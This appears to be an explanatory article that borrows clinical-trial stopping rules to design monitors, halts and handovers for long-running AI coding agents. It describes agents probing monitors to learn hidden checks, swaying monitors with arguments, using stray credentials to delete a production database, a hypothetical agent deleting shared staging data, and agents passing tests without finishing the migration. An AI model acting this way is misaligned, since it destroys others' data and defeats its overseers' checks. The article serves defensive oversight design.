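A monitor's decision to let work continue reveals something about the results. A trial sponsor that knows the stopping boundary can infer that the results haven't crossed it, and a coding agent told to continue can infer that it hasn't failed badly. One such answer reveals little, but an agent that gets an answer after each of 50 edits could learn a lot about the hidden checks by seeing which edits change the answer. The monitor should therefore run the hidden checks at only a few planned points.

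Human reviewers may also need blinding. In many clinical trials, a separate committee decides whether an event, such as a suspected heart attack, counts as an outcome, and its members don't know which treatment the patient received. A coding team faces a similar decision when a hidden test fails and the agent argues that the test is wrong. The reviewer should decide from the original request what the code ought to do before reading the agent's argument.

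### Cost, delay and ignored advice

A good monitor can cost more than it saves, as Claude Opus 5 sometimes did in the StopLoss study. To limit the cost, a team can run cheap rules all the time and use a strong reviewer only at planned points, or only on runs that could do serious damage. Clinical trials limit monitoring in a similar way. A trial's monitoring committee meets a few times rather than after every patient, and many low-risk trials don't have one.

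Delay is a harder problem. CAST's board planned to wait six months between its first two looks, while the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds. The FDA accepts that a committee may be impractical for a short trial, and suggests a pause before each dose increase or a faster review by an independent monitor. The pause has a close equivalent in coding, where the scaffold can halt the run before the agent moves from a sandbox to a shared test server, and again before it reaches a live system. Between those points, a classifier has to protect the system by blocking individual actions.

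Many monitors, such as the evaluator behind `/goal`, see only the transcript, so they depend on what the agent chose to show. Giving them read access to the code and the scaffold's own logs fixes much of this problem. Showing them more of the agent's reasoning is riskier, because a persuasive explanation can sway the monitor. Trial committees handle a similar tradeoff by having the sponsor's staff answer questions in an open session and then leave. A monitor could likewise ask the agent factual questions, check the answers against the code, and decide in a new conversation that leaves out the agent's arguments.

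The last objection is that people can ignore a monitor that only advises. One trial's protocol, *Efficacy of customized corneal crosslinking versus standard corneal crosslinking*, makes this harder by requiring investigators who reject any part of the board's advice to send that advice to the ethics committee with their reasons. A scaffold could be stricter and keep a run paused until a named person overrides the monitor in writing.

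A monitor can leave even real powers unused. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". A coding team can easily test one by starting a harmless run, triggering the stop and checking that every subagent and background command has ended.

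### Proposals for boards that oversee AI

Several proposals would give AI systems something like a trial's monitoring board, mostly for a whole company or national project. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team inside each leading AI laboratory, paid from a common fund. The team could block a short, published list of actions, including very large training runs and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. It would have more power than a trial's board, whose advice can be declined. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

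*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a single government-backed project to build highly capable AI. Any staff member worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger an initial halt, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to give the board evidence that resuming was safe. In medicine, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes safety review boards that record their reasons and can have a hospital suspend an AI system during an investigation.

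Companies have adopted little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level oversight of risk at only three of 12 AI companies. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, but a company's own directors aren't independent in the way a trial's committee is.

These boards would decide which systems a company may build or use, but they would not watch individual coding runs. A standing committee for each run would be impractical, but a single committee could approve the rules for thousands of runs, much as a trial's committee agrees to its charter in advance. It could also review a sample of stopped runs and every case where someone overrode the monitor.

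### Stops for programs and stops for people

A program can stop the agent if the team can define the condition in advance and a mistaken stop is easy to reverse, but a person has to decide when whether to stop depends on what the work is worth or what the user meant.

| Situation | What a program can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| The budget is spent | Stop the run | Whether to extend it |
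| The agent uses a credential from outside the task or turns off logging | Stop the run and withdraw access | What happened, and whether any work can continue |
| The monitor crashes or loses its logs | Pause the run until the monitor is back | Whether anything went wrong in the meantime |
| The required tests pass | End the run | Whether to accept the work |
| The run will probably fail | Stop it if the task is cheap and replaceable | Whether an important task deserves more money |
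| The user's permission is unclear | Hold back the action | What the user allowed |
| The agent says a hidden test is wrong | Keep the patch from merging | Whether to change the test or the patch |

Many scaffolds may mishandle a crashed monitor, because the easiest design lets the agent continue when a check doesn't respond. Trains use the safer design, stopping if the driver lets go of a lever. A scaffold can do the same by requiring a regular signal from the monitor and pausing the run when the signal is late.

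The graded halt proposed for the government project also suits coding agents. The team could let any monitor, even a cheap and unreliable one, pause a run for a few minutes while a stronger model reviews it. Only a person could end an important run permanently or discard its work. False alarms from the cheap monitor would then delay a run by minutes instead of ending it, so the team could make that monitor much more sensitive.

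## Handing the work back to a person

When a monitor pauses an overnight run, someone has to work out in the morning what the agent did, what it left running and what to do next. If none of this is clear, the stop saves tokens but wastes an hour of that person's time. The handover is therefore part of the stop, and the scaffold must be set up for it before the run begins.

### After a trial stops

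Investigators still have work to do after a trial stops recruiting. When the Brazilian stroke trial stopped enrolling, up to 47 patients still had to complete follow-up. When CAST's board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, hundreds of patients were still taking the drugs, and their doctors had to end treatment and decide on further care.

Results can also arrive after the decision, as they did in EMERGE. Similarly, a test suite that the agent starts just before stopping may finish ten minutes later and show that the patch works. The scaffold can either wait for such commands to finish or end them and list them as unfinished.

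The comparison with investigators and their patients fails in one respect, because a team can discard a patch. If the agent worked only in a sandbox, the team can delete the sandbox and do nothing more. Otherwise, the team has to follow up only on what the agent did outside it, such as starting a server or sending a message to a customer.

### What to leave behind

Suppose an agent reaches its spending limit while fixing the spreadsheet export from the earlier example. A good handover might look like this:

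| Item | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the code | Latest version builds, 2 of 214 tests fail; last version with all tests passing saved separately | Scaffold |
| Running processes | One test server still running, everything else ended | Scaffold |
| Changes outside the project | 40 rows added to the shared test database, with a script to remove them | Scaffold and agent |
| Reason for the stop | $40 spending limit reached | Scaffold |
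| What the agent tried | A larger buffer made no difference; reading the file in two passes fixed small files only | Agent |
| What is uncertain | Whether the last row also goes missing in files over 2 GB | Agent |
| Decision needed | Spend about $10 more on large files, or release the fix for small ones? | Agent |

The scaffold should supply as much of the handoff as it can from its own records, because agents tend to overrate their own work. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) warns against letting the agent's summary replace a review and recommends giving the reviewer the code changes, test results, logs and known gaps as well.

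Claude Code can rewind a project to an earlier point, but Anthropic says this doesn't reverse changes made by shell commands or, in the Agent SDK, edits made by subagents. A team that relies on rewinding should also commit the code to version control before the run, and have the agent write an undo script before it changes anything outside the project.

Some scaffolds require much less. OpenSymphony, a program that assigns tasks to unattended agents, instructs them to report only completed actions and blockers, and to leave out next steps for the user. This keeps reports short, but readers may not learn what the agent was unsure about.

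### How much a good note saves

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a poor handover hinders the next agent. They interrupted an agent on 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at up to three points in each run, and had another agent take over. The second agent always got the code as it stood. In some runs it also got the first agent's full log, a free-form summary or a note with fixed fields.

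A second agent using the same model needed a median of 99 events (model actions and tool outputs) to finish with only the code, 41 with the full log and 55 with the structured note. It solved 46% of the tasks with only the code, 53% with the log and 51% with the note, though the gain from the note was small enough that it could be due to chance. Notes mattered most when the first agent was interrupted while debugging, after a failed test and another edit. Without a note, the second agent needed 122 events in those cases, because the code didn't show what had failed or why the first agent had changed it.

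In 61 of the 181 interrupted states, the patch already passed the hidden tests, so whoever takes over should check whether the work is finished before changing it.

These successors were agents. A person would probably choose differently between the log and the note because of the reading time. The log added about 80,000 characters to the prompt, which take roughly an hour to read, while the structured note added fewer than 3,000, which take about two minutes.

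### When a question is worth asking

An agent can also return control for a moment by asking a question. Let q be the chance that the answer changes what the agent does, S the cost that the change avoids, c the cost of the interruption and w the cost of the wait. Asking is worthwhile when

qS > c + w

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe an agent that is building a daily sales report and doesn't know which time zone defines a business day. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants the server's time zone and a 30% chance of the head office's. Redoing the report later would cost $40, interrupting the user costs $5, and waiting for the reply costs $3. Asking would save an average of $12 in rework (0.30 × $40) and cost $8 ($5 + $3), so the agent should ask.

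If a comment in the code raises the agent's confidence to 90%, asking a person saves only $4 on average, so the agent should continue and state its assumption in the handover. The agent could also make the time zone a setting that costs $2 to change. Asking would then save only 60 cents on average, even at the original 70% confidence.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general formula that also works when there are many possible answers:

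value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

In the example, acting now costs $12 on average and acting on the answer costs nothing extra, so the answer is again worth $12. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. None of the tests involved coding, and the rule depends on how accurately the model estimates the likelihood of each answer.

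### Searching and working while the question waits

An agent with a question may be able to find the answer itself, perhaps in old bug reports. Wang and colleagues model an agent that can search for the answer, ask the user, or work on other parts of the task. The user is only sometimes available. In one case, the agent has no other work to do, and the penalties are 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for each search. There is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The agent should ask immediately if the penalty for interrupting the user is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

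An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching takes time away from that work. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of independent work raises the chance that the user has to answer from 50% to 75%, because the agent now asks before it searches. A team that judges agents by how rarely they ask would penalise this behaviour.

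When several agents are waiting for the same person, the order in which the person answers them also matters. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its own answer, while agent B has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third agent that can't find its own answer joins them, the person should answer B first, because A will probably solve its own problem and leave the person free to help the third. In simulations, a policy that accounted for these interactions reduced losses by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. The simulations assumed that the agents know these probabilities and that every answer is correct.

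### Early questions and late ones

Asking a question usually helps less as the run continues, because more of the work may depend on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a chosen point in the run. On tasks that used a variety of software tools, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. That rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through the run, but only to 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, learning it no longer helped.

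Late answers were more useful in coding. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a missing constraint, agents succeeded 68% of the time when they received it nine tenths of the way through, compared with 81% when they received it early and 56% when they never did. These figures are rough because the coding tests used only 18 task variants.

Agents may do best to ask most of their questions before writing any code. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), two models each tried to build software from incomplete requirements on 100 tasks, either asking all their questions first or being free to keep asking during the work. With one model, 30 tasks passed only when it asked everything first, and seven passed only when it could keep asking. With the other, the counts were 29 and three. Answers that arrived during the work may have disrupted earlier decisions.

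Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found in *Asking What Matters* that removing details from bug reports cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask only questions that mattered and that a user could plausibly answer. It recovered as much of the loss as GPT-5 did, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

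### When most alarms are false

A person who supervises many runs also has to respond to monitors. Suppose a team has 200 runs and 5% of them are in real trouble. Its monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- real alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.10 × 190 = 19

Only 9 of the 28 alarms are real. At 15 minutes each, checking them all takes seven hours, nearly five of them spent on runs with nothing wrong. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about two thirds of the time, so reviewers could easily get into the habit of doing that.

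Catching more of the troubled runs would barely help, because a monitor that caught all ten would still raise 19 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would help more, leaving about 13 alarms, 9 of them real. If agents improve so that only 2.5% of runs are in trouble, fewer than one alarm in five would be real at the 10% false-alarm rate.

People can follow only a few agents closely. The Decoder reports that OpenAI engineers found it nearly impossible to run more than three to five sessions at once without constant switching ruining their productivity. OpenAI responded by having agents take work directly from the task tracker instead of having engineers supervise each session. Automatic checks can also reduce interruptions. Cursor says users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode. At that rate, 200 chats would still include about 14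 with interruptions.

### Approving by habit

When people have too much to check, they may approve things they shouldn't, as 86% of testers did with a dangerous command in the permission-prompt experiment. Users' settings show a similar pattern. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had created a standing approval for shell commands, and most of these approvals were broad enough to allow almost anything.

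Reviews of finished code have become thinner too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year, and the company reached that target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

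| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company now handles about 310 pull requests for every 100 it used to handle. Roughly 99 of those 310 get no human review, compared with 11 of the original 100. The typical reviewer still comments on about three pull requests a month but approves about twice as many as before without comment.

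The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring but not conclusive. This measure misses outages and code that is hard to maintain, and reviewers who read less may also notice fewer mistakes. Reviewers seem to be reading less because they are overloaded, more than because they blindly trust AI, since AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

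Open-source projects vary more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI-related projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI but fewer than 30% of those from accounts that run fleets of agents. In early 2024, before such tools were in use, people reviewed only about 50% of those accounts' pull requests, so agents can't explain the whole gap. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

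### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

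Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Of Claude's own stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 12% to get missing credentials or access. Of people's interruptions, 32% were to supply technical context or a correction, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

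These figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, and Claude itself classified the reasons. They are also weak evidence about overnight work, because the median turn lasted only 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Checking every step or inspecting results

Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, argues that people should set the goals and improve the instructions and tests an agent works with. If the agent produces bad code, the person changes whatever led to it instead of correcting the code by hand. Some developers think a person should check every piece of code an agent writes, but Morris argues that this makes people a bottleneck.

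The usage data partly support Morris. In about 400,000 sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). They also reject far more of Claude's plans than of its individual commands, so their attention is probably more useful at the planning stage.

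Closer human involvement is easiest to justify when a run is in trouble. Morris accepts that a developer can sometimes fix in seconds what an agent keeps getting wrong. Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 15% of troubled sessions with expert users and 4% of those with novices. The handover should therefore go to someone who knows the subject rather than to whoever is available.

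Morris's approach still depends on someone inspecting the results, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, careful inspection didn't keep up with the work. Setting goals and inspecting results is still the better choice for most work that a team can easily undo, but only if the team limits its runs to what it can inspect. Osmani suggests asking how quickly the team would notice a mistake, how cleanly it could undo one and what would prove that the work is right. A change to a live customer database may do badly on all three, so a person should check that step directly.

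Suppose a team's agents produce 40 patches a day and its developers can read 12 carefully. They could read the nine riskiest and choose the other three at random from the remaining 31, which would otherwise go out with only automated checks. After 33 working days, they would have read 99 randomly chosen patches. If none had a serious defect, the upper limit on the defect rate among those 31 would be about 3% by the rule of three, or roughly one bad patch a day.

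## A stopping plan worked through for one long run

This section applies the rules together in a plan for one invented run, whose settings and costs are only illustrative. A team wants an agent to move a service from an old database library to a new one. The service has 200 files that use the old library, and 1,200 tests that take ten minutes to run. The agent can work for up to twelve hours, at about $20 an hour. It has a sandbox with a copy of the code and an account on a staging database, which holds test data and is shared with two other teams. It has no access to production.

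### What counts as progress

Passing tests can't measure progress here, because the original code already passes all of them. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 whole-project migrations. In 30 of 520 runs, the code passed every test but failed an audit of whether the agent had really migrated the project. In another 252, the agent completed the migration but broke something.

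Counting converted files, by contrast, can overstate progress. In *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration* (2025), an older model made more than 80% of the required changes in eight of ten projects, but more than 80% of the tests passed in only five of those eight.

The team therefore combines the two. After every ten files or so, the scaffold runs all the tests and saves a checkpoint if they pass. Progress is the number of files in the latest checkpoint that no longer use the old library. *Running a Codex Agent for 42h* describes a similar approach, in which the developer split the main part of a large restructuring into 18 checkpoints that each had to leave the app fit to ship.

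This count can still overstate progress. Agents may do the easy files first, so 100 files may be much less than half the work. *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (Asana, 2026) reports that the company's engineers told their agents to work in this order. An agent could also send every database call through one new file that still uses the old library, and the count would be nearly perfect. To catch this, the scaffold uninstalls the old library before the final tests.

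### The complete plan

| Element | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Converted files in the latest checkpoint | Tests and file counts each miss what the other catches |
| Looks | Every two hours, starting from 8 a.m. | Someone is at work to respond until hour ten |
| Success | Project tests and 20 withheld checks pass twice on one unchanged patch, with the old library uninstalled | One pass could be luck |
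| Futility | From hour four, an alert to the owner if the count has risen by fewer than ten in two hours | The team has too few similar past runs to know how often the alert is wrong |
| Harm | One attempt at a listed action halts the run | The first such action could do all the damage |
| Caps | 12 hours and $300 | This is the most the team will risk on one attempt |
| Who receives a stop | The on-call engineer for harm, the run's owner for everything else | Each can act on what they receive |
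| Changes to the plan | Only people can make them, and every change goes in a log | An agent that can move its own limits has none |

The scaffold tests for success when the agent says it is done, or when a look shows that all 200 files are converted. A developer has written 60 checks based on real requests to the original service, withheld them from the agent, and divided them into three sets. If the patch fails a set, the agent sees that set and continues working, and the scaffold uses a new set for the next attempt. After a third failure, the owner decides what to do.

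Before the run, the team tests the checks. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* advises running them on the original code, which should pass, and on deliberately broken code, which should fail.

The second pass protects only against unreliable checks. If a wrong patch has an independent 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 0.25% chance of passing twice, or about 0.75% over three attempts. A second pass doesn't help with behaviour that the checks never test. In Hong and colleagues' study, 88 runs passed both the audit and every fixed test, but other agents found a fault in 60 of them, typically within about 17 minutes. The team therefore sets aside another $40 for two agents to spend an hour looking for differences between the old and new versions before the owner merges the patch.

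After the futility alert goes out, the agent keeps working for up to 30 minutes. If the owner hasn't answered by then, the scaffold pauses the run. As with a non-binding boundary in a trial, the owner can let the run continue.

Four kinds of action halt the run at the first attempt:

- using a credential that the team didn't issue for this run
- contacting a server that isn't on the run's approved list
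- deleting or emptying any database or table that the run didn't create
- changing the plan, the logs or the withheld checks.

The list is short because a false alarm ends the run. A program can recognise most of the listed actions without a classifier, and it blocks them before they run.

Some clinical trials have a similar rule. A vaccine trial described in slides from IABS pauses further doses after one serious event that may be related to the vaccine, but continues follow-up and blood tests. The migration team halts the agent and withdraws its credentials, but leaves logging running.

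The team also has to confirm that the agent can't reach production. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment too, until it found a token that gave it access to production. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Before the migration starts, a developer searches the project for stray credentials and tries to reach production from inside the sandbox.

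### Changing the plan during the run

The FDA's draft E20 guideline covers changes that investigators plan before a trial starts, not ones they think of after seeing unexpected results. The migration plan allows one change planned in advance. If at least 180 files are finished at hour twelve, the owner may add three hours and $75.

For other changes, anyone on the team can make the plan stricter immediately, for example by removing a server from the approved list. Loosening it requires a second developer who hasn't seen the results of the withheld checks. The team can drop a withheld check only if the original request shows that the behaviour was supposed to change.

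Each log entry gives the time, the old and new settings, the reason for the change, who approved it and how many files were finished. The file count is useful later because raising the spending cap after 195 files is a very different decision from raising it after 60.

Claude Code can log or block changes to its settings during a session, according to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*. But a hook that blocks Claude's editing tools from changing a file doesn't stop shell commands from changing it, according to the same guide. So the team should keep the plan and its log under a separate account, in files the agent can't write to.

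The agent's working instructions are separate from the stopping plan, and the owner can improve them at any time. In Anthropic's migrations, when reviewers kept finding the same mistake, developers added a rule to a shared rulebook and had agents redo the affected files. Redoing files could lower the count from 120 to 90, so the owner should log the change and measure progress from the new count at the next look.

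### Finished at hour five

At 12:10 p.m., the agent has converted all 200 files and reports that it is done. The project's tests pass, but one withheld check fails because a search with no matches returns an error instead of an empty list. The agent sees the set containing that check, fixes the search and tries again. At 1 p.m., the new patch passes the second set of checks twice, and the run ends, having cost $100. The owner gets the patch an hour later, with the two reviewing agents' findings.

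Suppose the team had instead set only a cap of 1,500 steps, which would take this agent about twelve hours. The run would have ended the first time the agent said it was done, about 520 steps in. That would have saved $17 but left the search broken. If the agent had kept rechecking its work without saying it was done, the cap would have let it continue until 8 p.m. and spend another $140.

### Stalled at hour six

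The count is 70 files at hour two, 128 at hour four and 131 at hour six. At 2 p.m. the scaffold sends the owner an alert with the failing tests and the agent's account of what it has tried. The 69 remaining files all use nested transactions, which group some database changes inside others so that the service can undo them separately. The new library handles these differently, and the agent has tried four fixes.

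The owner decides that this part of the service needs a redesign and stops the run at $120. The 131 converted files are saved in a checkpoint, and the service can use both libraries for now. If the problem had needed only a quick decision, the owner could have made it and let the agent continue.

Under the step cap, the agent could have spent another six hours and $120 on failed fixes. The owner might not have heard about the problem until evening, and could then have received a half-edited project.

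The same alert could go out when nothing is wrong. An agent might spend two hours on one shared file that 60 others depend on, then convert all 60 quickly. An automatic rule would stop that run, but an owner who looks at the work can see why the count is flat.

### An attempted deletion at hour three

At 11 a.m., a failed test leaves some tables in the staging database half changed. The agent decides to delete the whole database and rebuild it from the project's setup script, which would destroy the other two teams' test data.

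The scaffold blocks the command, halts the run and disables the agent's database account. If the scaffold had failed to block the command, the database should still have rejected it, because the account can delete only what the run created. The on-call engineer receives the command and the 20 steps before it, confirms that the data is intact and sets up a separate database for the migration. The owner then starts a new session from the last checkpoint. The team loses about an hour and any work done since that checkpoint.

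A step cap alone would not have stopped the deletion, because the run would have been at only about step 375 of 1,500. The agent could then have rebuilt the tables it needed, passed every test and reported success.

### A hundred such runs

Whether the futility rule is worth having depends on how many good runs it stops. Suppose the team does 100 migrations like this one, and that

- 60 would succeed, after an average of eight hours ($160 each)
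- 40 would fail, after using all twelve hours ($240 each)
- the rule catches half of the failing runs, at hour six on average, and saves $120 on each
- a good run that the rule stops would have needed another four hours ($80)
- a finished migration is worth $2,000, or 20 hours of a developer's time at $100 an hour.

Without the rule, the runs cost $19,200, or $320 per success. The table shows what happens if the rule stops runs automatically and nobody resumes them.

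| Good runs stopped | False-stop rate | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success | Net gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | $19,200 | 60 | $320 | – |
| 0 | 0% | $16,800 | 60 | $280 | $2,400 |
| 1 | 1.7% | $16,720 | 59 | $283 | $480 |
| 3 | 5% | $16,560 | 57 | $291 | −$3,360 |
| 6 | 10% | $16,320 | 54 | $302 | −$9,120 |
| 10 | 16.7% | $16,000 | 50 | $320 | −$16,800 |
| 12 | 20% | $15,840 | 48 | $330 | −$20,640 |

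The rule lowers the cost per success as long as it stops fewer than ten good runs. But if we count the value of the lost migrations, the rule is no longer worth using once it stops two. The $2,000 value is probably low for a 200-file migration, and a higher value would make false stops more expensive.

The assumed savings are realistic. At a 5% false-stop rate, the rule saves 14% of the total cost, while Wang and colleagues' monitor saved 15–20% of tokens at the same target rate. Liang and colleagues found that a median of 64.5% of the run's cost remained at correct stops, compared with 50% here, but that figure comes from only eight runs. The assumption that the rule catches half of the failures is optimistic, since their main monitor never caught more than 44%.

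The rule's value also depends on the success rate. Hong and colleagues accepted only 14 of 182 framework migrations, though they required a patch with no detectable fault. If only 20 of the 100 runs would succeed, a 5% false-stop rate would end one of those 20 early, and the rule would leave the team $2,880 better off.

Suppose the owner reviews each alert, which takes 15 minutes and costs $25. The row with six false stops has 26 alerts, so the reviews cost $650. The owner stops 15 of the 20 failing runs, lets three continue and rescues the other two by making a decision the agent needed. The owner also stops one of the six good runs by mistake. The team saves $1,230 after paying for the reviews and ends up with 61 successes, for a net gain of $3,230 instead of a loss of $9,120.

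The team would lose $770 with no rescues and gain $1,230 with one. In this example, the alert is worth having mainly because it brings help to a stuck agent, and less because it saves money on hopeless runs.

### Trial devices and their counterparts

| Clinical trial | Migration run | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Plan written before the run | Well |
| Main outcome | Withheld checks with the old library uninstalled | Fairly well, but the checks can miss faults |
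| Planned number of patients | Caps on time and money | Poorly, since the work may be unfinished at the cap |
| Information fraction | Share of the 200 files converted | Partly, since the hardest files may come last |
| Boundary for benefit | Two passes, with at most three attempts | Partly, since nobody knows the true error rate |
| Conditional power | None | No formula gives the chance that this run will succeed |
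| Non-binding futility boundary | Alert to the owner | Well, though the threshold is a guess |
| Pause after one serious event | List of actions that halt the run | Well, and the scaffold can act before any damage |
| Data monitoring committee | Scaffold, on-call engineer and second developer | Partly, since the owner still makes most decisions |
| Blinding | Withheld checks | Partly, since the agent learns from each failed attempt |
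| Comparison group | None | A single run has nothing to compare with |
| Independent patients | None | Each step depends on earlier ones |
| Protocol amendment | Logged change to the plan | Well |
| Follow-up after stopping | Reviewing agents and checks on the staging database | Well |

### What a ten-minute run needs

This plan might take a developer a day to prepare, mostly to write the withheld checks, which is far too long for a small bug fix. Even on large jobs, simple instructions can work better. Asana's engineers used a five-sentence prompt to replace a testing library throughout their frontend code, and found that most of the more elaborate setups they tried made the results worse. Those setups changed how the agents worked by adding tracked tickets, running notes and longer instructions. A stopping plan can stay outside the prompt, so the agent's instructions can be just as short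 as Asana's.

A ten-minute run needs only three parts of the plan:

- **A cap.** A limit of $5 and 20 minutes is enough for most small fixes.
- **The harm list.** Deleting a database takes seconds, so a short run needs the same protection as a long one. The team can write the list once and use it for every run.
- **A final test that the scaffold runs.** It should fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

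The person who started the run can receive every stop. Scheduled looks and futility alerts aren't worthwhile, because reviewing one alert costs $25 and the whole run costs about $3. Withheld checks are worth writing only if a mistake would be expensive.

The team should base these choices on what the agent can access as well as how long it will work. A ten-minute run with a production password needs stronger safeguards than this twelve-hour migration.
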